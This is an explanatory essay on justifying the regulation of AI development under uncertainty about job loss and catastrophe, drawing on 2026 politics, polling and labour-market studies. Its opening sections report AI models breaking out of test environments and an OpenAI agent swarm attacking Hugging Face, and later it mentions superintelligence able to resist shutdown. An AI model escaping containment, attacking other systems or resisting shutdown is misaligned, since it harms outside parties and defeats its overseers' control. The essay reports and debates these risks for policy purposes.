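# Justifying the regulation of AI development when job loss and catastrophe are uncertain

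## The dispute and what it takes to justify a rule

Regulating AI development means setting legal rules for the companies that build AI systems, not for the people who use them. Supporters mainly argue that AI may take away people's work and may cause a catastrophe. Nobody can forecast either harm with confidence, but the burdens of a rule passed today begin right away. This makes it hard to say how much regulation these fears can justify.

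In September 2026 the question moved to the centre of American politics. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In the most serious incident, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace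 the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He proposed pacing, which means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, so that safety work has time to keep up.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, but President Trump opposed it. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and argued that efforts to limit the technology pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by complaining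 about "fearmongering" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook for AI.

### Two different fears

Job loss is partly observable through records of payrolls, layoffs and job advertisements, though economists can disagree about what those records show. The losses fall on many people one at a time, and people who lose a job often find another, though sometimes a worse one. How often they find new work is disputed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI may displace workers permanently because it substitutes for human thinking more broadly than earlier machines did.

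A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or worse. AI has never caused one, so there are no past cases to count. A catastrophe could harm everyone at once, including people who never used AI, and it may be irreversible. The most extreme kind is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a historic disaster, but a smaller one than mass death, and evidence that it is near is only indirect evidence about the risk of mass death.

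The two fears also call for different remedies. For job loss, Amodei proposes better statistics, wage insurance (which compensates people who have to take lower-paid work), tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if the losses turn out large and lasting, long-term income support. For catastrophe, he proposes testing models and blocking the dangerous ones. A model could pass all those tests and still put accountants out of work. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) make this point in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, arguing that the leading AI companies have a narrow agenda, which aims to keep powerful systems under human control but barely addresses who gains and who loses from systems that work as intended.

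People also want AI regulated because of fraud, invasions of privacy, and the power it may concentrate in a few companies or governments, and each of those concerns would need its own argument.

### Four terms

Here "risk" means a possible harm whose probability people can estimate with reasonable confidence, rather than any danger, as in everyday speech. Car crashes are the standard example because insurers have records of millions of them and can predict next year's total fairly well.

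Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the list of possible outcomes. AI catastrophe is an example. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) report in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10 percent. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, considers the dangers overblown. They disagree about what AI systems will become able to do and how those systems will then behave, and there are no accident statistics for either of them to draw on.

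An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision to run the agents that attacked it. The damage was small that time, but OpenAI had taken a risk that exposed another company to losses.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one in the first half of 2026, and Amodei says it "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world. Because the most capable models change over time, a law on frontier AI has to identify the models it covers by something measurable, such as the amount of computing power used to build them.

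### What a government could do

Members of Congress answered Coxon's posts within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes proposals running from a compulsory "kill switch" to a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence, though Republican leaders showed no hurry to take any of them up. The full range of measures looks like this, in rising order of the burden on developers:

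1. Disclosure: developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents.
2. Audit: an outside body checks whether developers do what they say they do.
3. Mandatory testing: models above a set size must go through tests for named dangers.
4. Liability: developers pay for harm that their models cause.
5. Tax: companies pay more for an activity that lawmakers want less of, such as replacing staff with AI.
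6. Licensing: nobody may build or release a frontier model without a permit.
7. Pacing: governments, or companies acting together, control when developers build models above a given level of capability.
8. Ban: nobody may build a certain kind of AI at all.

This order is approximate. A small tax may cost a company less than strict testing, and testing is close to licensing if the government can block a model that fails.

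Amodei came to support heavier measures on this list. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the dangers would take, and that a detailed law would probably have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real hazards. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure. By the time he wrote that essay, before the Hugging Face attack, he wanted mandatory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft, with government power to block or reverse a release. By September he also wanted pacing. One can doubt his reading of the evidence and still accept his principle that a heavier measure needs a better case.

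### The argument a proposal has to complete

Whichever measure someone favours, the case for it has six premises:

1. A harm is possible.
2. AI development would cause it.
3. Markets and existing law will not prevent it.
4. The measure would reduce it.
5. The gain is worth the cost.
6. No cheaper measure does as well.

If one premise fails, the case for that measure fails, though the case for another measure may still hold. None of the six premises requires certainty. The first is very easy to satisfy, since many terrible things are possible. The probability and severity of the harm start to matter at the fifth, where someone has to weigh the harm against the measure's downsides.

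Much of the September quarrel was nonetheless about the first premise, which Trump flatly denied with the word "hoax." His other argument, that limits on AI would help China, concerns the fifth premise. It would be just as strong if the danger were real, so it needs a separate answer.

The second premise is about what would have happened without AI. A company that blames AI for its layoffs might have cut the same jobs anyway, and a terrorist who consulted a chatbot might have managed with a textbook. Only the difference AI makes counts in favour of regulating it. For a swarm of out-of-control AI agents, this premise is trivially true, so the argument depends on the other premises.

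The sides are harder to predict on the third premise. Companies ordinarily have their own reasons to avoid disasters, which lose them customers and bring lawsuits. Coxon claims that competition overrides those reasons: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investors' cash are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and adds that regulation changes what the market rewards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about markets. He describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose the company with the better safety practices and tell its rivals why, and the rivals copy those practices. He grants that the race to the bottom is also "very real", and he wants legislation. Wimbish and Dayen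 object on different grounds. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws, and they think the plan for the biggest companies to coordinate a slowdown could create a cartel.

On 29 September, the White House took its own position on the third premise when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalized industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding". If the companies keep to it, the case for a law gets weaker. But the externality remains, and a promise without a penalty is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive, which is the situation Coxon describes.

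The fourth premise concerns whether a measure acts on the cause of the harm. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, rules about training and testing can make a catastrophe less likely. If the odds were fixed, testing would not reduce the risk and only a ban would help.

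The fourth premise is complicated by the fact that an American law binds companies operating in America. If Chinese developers carry on as before, a slowdown might only change who builds the dangerous system. After a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, explaining Beijing's side of the problem to ABC News, asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to computing power. The answer matters a great deal to the case for pacing but little to the case for disclosure, because Americans learn something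 from an American company's test results whatever China decides.

The fifth premise concerns the benefits that a rule would delay or prevent. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. For anyone who shares that belief, a year's delay means more people die, so a slowdown has to prevent a great deal of harm to be worth it. He also concedes, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well, so a rule may be more burdensome and less protective than they planned. The sixth premise concerns how a rule compares with other measures. A supporter of a ban has to explain why testing, with power to block a release, would not be enough.

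The six premises do not concern the motives of those who ask for regulation, so suspicion about those motives does not make any premise false. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and Trump found it suspicious that an industry's leaders would ask for rules at all. Such suspicion is a good reason to check the companies' claims and to keep them from writing the rules alone.

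### Right about the danger, wrong about the remedy

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense even if premise 1 is true and future AI could kill people on a vast scale. He asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers who wanted to learn how to control dangerous systems had nothing suitable to study. He compares it to doing human psychology on bacteria. On this view, the pause would have delayed the danger a little without reducing it, so the argument for the pause fails at premise 4.

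Supporters of a pause can reply that time is useful for more than laboratory work, since legislators could have spent it writing laws and setting up agencies. Amodei himself now counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. But supporters also need to name the work that a pause would allow and give a reason to think it would get done. Arguments about jobs can also fail to show that a pause would help. Even if AI is replacing call-centre staff, employers could keep using the current frontier model during a pause on the next one.

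## Public concern as a reason to regulate

Most Americans worry about AI, and most want stricter rules for it. Some supporters of regulation treat this worry as a reason for new rules, regardless of any forecast of what AI will do. Whether they are right depends partly on what people fear, which pollsters have asked about in many ways.

### What people fear

In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was developing too quickly (76 percent versus 54 percent). Pew Research Center found almost the same overall share, 63 percent, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), though it asked in February, months before Coxon's posts, and offered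 "not sure" as an answer.

Small changes in wording can change survey answers considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of attitudes to AI. He used only surveys with random samples and excluded online polls that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent agreed. In all five of Roser's surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one.

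Opinion is milder in parts of Europe. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which half of Americans thought AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than four in ten people were neutral about AI's merits or did not know.

More people fear that AI will take jobs than fear that it will cause a catastrophe, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The gap is wide when pollsters ask people what they expect to happen. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that in March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 30 percent feared for their own job. By comparison, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports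 that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

The gap is much narrower when pollsters ask about threats and concerns. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition and 60 percent for illegal immigration, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with Jain's 27 percent, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. The gap disappeared when AP-NORC asked what the government should treat as highly important, with about eight in ten choosing keeping AI under human control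 and about as many choosing protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

People fear different causes of an AI catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked which was the bigger worry, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Rules that keep an AI system obedient to its owner would do little to address the more common worry.

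### Slower, but not stopped

In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 47 percent chose slowing down, the most popular of four options, and another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

That 30 percent is much lower than the support found in a poll that Common Dreams reported at about the same time. More than two-thirds of voters in that poll agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist a shutdown. The answers offered probably explain much of the difference. Quinnipiac's respondents could pick a slowdown, and many who would accept a pause may have preferred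 that option, whereas people asked about a single proposal can only back it or reject it.

Pollsters get even higher numbers when they ask whether people agree with a statement, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* used this format, and between 82 and 86 percent agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control. True support is probably somewhat lower.

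### Eleven countries before the alarm

The American polls from the autumn of 2026 were taken at a tense moment. Sacchi and Buzzelli provide a baseline from a calmer period, a survey called SCOaPP-11. Researchers from universities in Turin, Copenhagen and Sussex designed it with a South Korean institute for social policy. They questioned 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and four Nordic countries. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, but both dates precede the 2026 debate.

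A majority in every country surveyed said an independent authority should monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. According to Dessewffy's figures, many Italians have not decided whether AI is good or bad, so it seems that people can support regulation before they have formed an opinion of the technology.

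The researchers also described different effects of AI on employment to respondents and asked how strictly the government should regulate AI at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. It fell sharply when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected answers across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to it as anyone else.

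Surprisingly, demand for strict rules did not peak when profits rose, as it would have if people mainly resented companies that get rich by firing staff. Respondents seem to have weighed gains against losses and objected most to job losses that brought no gains. Their support for strict workplace rules therefore depends on how AI affects employment, which they could not learn from the survey.

### Concern as a democratic mandate

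The democratic argument is that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone may impose it on them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which voters asked for this. The argument is that since most people want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, the government should give them what they want. This can hold even if their fears are inaccurate. It depends mainly on whether the poll answers express real policy preferences, which people would keep if they learned more about AI and the policy's drawbacks.

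Critics doubt that people know enough to have such preferences. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) concluded that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge, based on a survey of a non-random sample of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. The preferences may also be weak. Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's study named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

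Supporters can reply that voters also know little about monetary policy or missile defence, and nobody concludes that their votes on those subjects should not count. Concern about AI is also common among people who use it heavily. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 34 percent of heavy users gave a negative answer about AI and 23 percent a positive one, compared with 46 percent and 11 percent of non-users. Jain's poll on priorities came before the attack on Hugging Face. By October, many candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

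Support for regulation has so far held up fairly well when pollsters mention its drawbacks, despite the objection that it would fade. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were against. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it let China take the lead. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten wanted careful development and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

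These tradeoffs are easy to accept, however. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast wouldn't mind a slowdown, and losing a lead over China is remote from daily life. A harder test would mention a cancer drug that arrives five years late. The SCOaPP-11 scenarios come closer to this because their tradeoff includes a concrete gain, new jobs, and support fell in those scenarios. CSAIP, which combines opinion research with policy design, describes another good method in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It tested 79 economic policies and gave respondents arguments for and against them, but it still warns that the most popular policies may not be the best.

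Independent safety standards have about as clear a public mandate as polls can give. The mandate for stopping development is much less clear, since support ranges from three in ten to more than two-thirds depending on the poll. Fox News also found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well.

### Concern as evidence of harm

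A different argument is that if so many people are afraid of AI, there is probably something to be afraid of. This works only if people would fear AI less if it were less dangerous.

Public concern is sometimes evidence of job loss. An illustrator whose clients have switched to AI knows about lost work that official statistics may take months to record. But nobody has first-hand experience of an AI catastrophe, and when many people worry because they have read the same alarming posts, their concerns are not independent evidence of the risk.

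Public opinion also seems to react only weakly to news. In March, about 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53 percent said so, even though AI agents had attacked a company and Amodei had called for a slowdown in between. Because the question was about daily life, it provides only weak evidence about fears of catastrophe. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* found that giving people news about how technology would affect jobs changed their views on regulation only modestly on average.

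The legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified a deeper problem, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome is vivid and frightening, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 if it was 99 percent. For a possible loss of $20, the answers were $1 and $18, so they depended much more on the odds. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody. Fear that comes from such images could be just as strong if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million as if it were one in ten.

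One reply is that experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the public is not ignoring a known number. That is correct, but public fear still does not measure the risk. A better reply is that people can also neglect probability by reacting too little to a large risk. The voters who think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher are hardly overreacting to a small one. Public calm would therefore be no better a guide to the danger than public fear.

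### Fear as a harm in itself

Fear is unpleasant and changes what people do, so it can harm them even when it is mistaken. Someone who expects AI to destroy their profession may lose sleep or give up a training course that would have helped them. Sunstein accepts that regulators should count these harms. But to justify a rule on this basis, supporters also need the premise that it would reduce the fear at lower cost than other remedies.

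Accurate information is the obvious alternative to regulation for reducing public fear. Regulation could increase that fear, since people may take a new law as official confirmation that the danger is real. If fear alone were enough to justify a rule, anyone who wanted to burden a rival could start by frightening the public. Polls also do not measure how much people suffer from their concern, since someone who tells an interviewer that they are "somewhat concerned" may not think about AI again that week.

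But information calms people only if they trust whoever provides it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An independent auditor might reassure people who don't trust the companies. Public concern therefore gives some extra support to disclosure and audits, which are cheap and would be useful anyway, but very little to a ban, which would be an expensive way to relieve anxiety.

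### Two towns

Suppose the people of Ashton are terrified of a chemical plant that releases only steam. In a poll, 80 percent want the council to order a $10 million filter. The people of Belford never think about their plant, which leaks an odourless gas that will kill one resident in a hundred, and only 5 percent of them want a filter. In 1992, the economist Paul Portney posed a problem much like Ashton's, about a town that fears its harmless drinking water.

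If both councils follow the polls, Ashton will install a filter that saves nobody, and people in Belford will die because they don't have one. Belford's council should install one even though hardly anyone has asked for it, because the residents would want it if they knew about the gas.

Ashton is the harder case. Its council should start with an inspection and publish the results. If the residents still want the filter and will pay for it themselves, they are entitled to buy it, much as they could vote to buy a fountain. It is harder to defend making the plant's workers lose their jobs over a danger that does not exist. Similarly, a majority has more authority to accept slower AI progress for itself than to impose it on patients waiting for a treatment, or on people in other countries who had no vote.

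With AI, no inspector can yet settle which town we live in. The polls could look the same in either one.

### What concern can settle

Some disputes about AI are about values, and the public's view should carry great weight in them. Voters can decide how much economic growth they would give up for more safety, whether workers in a few occupations should bear losses so that everyone else gets cheaper services, and whether a company may expose strangers to danger without their consent. Experts have no special authority on these questions. These questions matter to the case for regulation mainly at the fifth premise, where someone has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

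The other premises are mostly factual, and opinion polls cannot establish how many jobs AI will destroy, how likely a catastrophe is, or whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model. A voter might accept a ten-year delay in new medicines to avoid a 5 percent chance of human extinction. She is entitled to make that trade-off, but she needs other evidence that the chance is 5 percent and that a delay would remove it.

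## What is known about AI and job loss

By late 2026, economists had found no sign that AI was putting large numbers of Americans out of work, though AI may have made it harder for some young people to start an office career. Both findings are about the past, and forecasts of how AI will affect jobs rest on different evidence.

### How researchers look for an effect

Nobody records the people a company would have hired without AI, so economists compare jobs that AI could largely do with jobs that it could not.

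Studies of AI and job loss often start by scoring each occupation for AI exposure, the share of its tasks that current AI could do or speed up. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) explains a common score, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Human experts and the AI model GPT-4 judged the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, and counts for half if the model would need extra software to do so. On a scale from 0 to 1, office cleaners score 0.03, general office clerks 0.60 and one large group of software developers 0.77.

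Researchers sort occupations into groups, often five, by their exposure to AI and track employment or unemployment in each group, starting before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They use the less exposed groups to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed ones without AI. This works only if nothing else hit the more exposed jobs harder in the same years.

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, names three possible causes of weaker hiring of beginners other than AI. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back. Remote work can slow learning on the job, which makes beginners less attractive to employers. Casey Nemecek of SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation,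 describes an analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles in which the classes of 2021 and 2022 already entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, which means the decline began before ChatGPT.

Comparisons between age groups can also mislead. Iscenko and Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers lay off nobody but stop all hiring for a year. By the end of the year nobody is 22, so the group aged 22–25 has shrunk by a quarter while the older groups are as large as before. Employers would seem to have singled out young workers, even though they had stopped hiring people of every age.

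### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

The study found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This 19 percent gap is the study's headline figure, and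 it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost jobs exposed to AI at a lower rate than before. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, according to a classification of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as a helper. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

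The researchers also tested the rival explanations. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the gap, though the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to 15 points.

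Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cut the estimate from 18 to 9. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, because the adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, but corrects a distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared.

Pandemic hiring explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Occupations exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and had lost that advantage by November 2022. If the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped there, but these occupations fell roughly another 17 points.

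A more serious doubt is whether ADP's customers are typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

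Results from other countries differ. Hernæs and Kostøl studied private-sector employment in Norway, where people use AI more than almost anywhere else. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. They found no clear decline among exposed young workers as a group, although they did find one in software development.

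In a Swedish study, employment of AI-exposed workers aged 22–25 fell by 5.5 percent, partly because of interest rates. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had adopted chatbots at work with those who had not, and could rule out effects on employment and earnings larger than 2 percent. Young Danes' employment declined much as young Americans' did, but workplaces' use of AI did not explain the decline.

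### Unemployment

If AI were keeping recent graduates from finding any work, their unemployment rate should have risen in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise among people aged 22–25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying, using the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. June, July and August matter most because new graduates are looking for their first job then, and unemployment in this group is almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

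Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in 2026 compared with the same months in the previous four years. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

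SIEPR puts the unemployment rate for graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. Fairlie and Wu warn that choosing a base year is difficult because the pandemic disrupted the labour market so much.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) studied workers of all ages for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. He found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

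*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) shows the same slowdown. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points among people who are almost always employed and by 2 points among people who are unemployed more often. The difference between these declines is larger than in any earlier recession. In the Great Recession, for example, the two groups' rates fell by 19 and 10 points. Since 2023, the largest falls have been in occupations highly exposed to AI.

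But AI cannot explain most of the slowdown. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that exposed workers with stable work histories account for at most a third of the fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment, while workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's difficulties to a general decline in job openings, and a smaller share to demand for AI-related jobs.

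The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

### How these findings fit together

A company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If ten of its hundred programmers leave and it replaces five, the layoff statistics don't change, but five people who would have had a job there must look elsewhere. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of such missing hires by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April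 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 drop is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace. Growth might have slowed without AI, and the researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

California may be an exception to the pattern of few layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman's team that AI-exposed graduates in California face higher layoff rates.

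Changes in employment among young workers also have little effect on the totals. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and somewhat over half of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers therefore equals about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, during a period when total employment grew by 6 percent. Economists at the Dallas Fed also found lower employment among exposed young workers. Even if each missing job had left one person unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to Fort Worth Inc.

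The Dallas Fed traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, where most students are, so many of the missing jobs did not add to unemployment. Someone who cannot find a programming job may stay in education or take a job in a shop. If she takes the shop job, the number of young people in exposed work falls and the number in less exposed work rises. Both changes widen the 19 percent gap, but unemployment stays the same.

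Some graduates seem to be settling for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate does not measure that loss of earnings.

Kaymak's result is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's because Kaymak describes people who have had a job and are looking for another, while Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates, many of whom were looking for their first job.

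Other findings do conflict. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, which is hard to reconcile with Kaymak's finding. Differences in exposure scores may explain the conflict, since researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed. SIEPR used a score that compares AI's progress with the abilities a job requires, while Borovičková and Macaluso used one that matches tasks to AI patents. Borovičková and Macaluso also found only a modest drop in job-finding among new entrants, who would be expected to suffer most if the payroll study is right.

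### Why forecasts differ

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025). He also thought unemployment could reach 20 percent. People who expect rapid replacement point out that companies are adopting AI unusually fast, and that it can do mental work in many occupations at once. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI may find that it has also reduced demand for claims clerks and office administrators.

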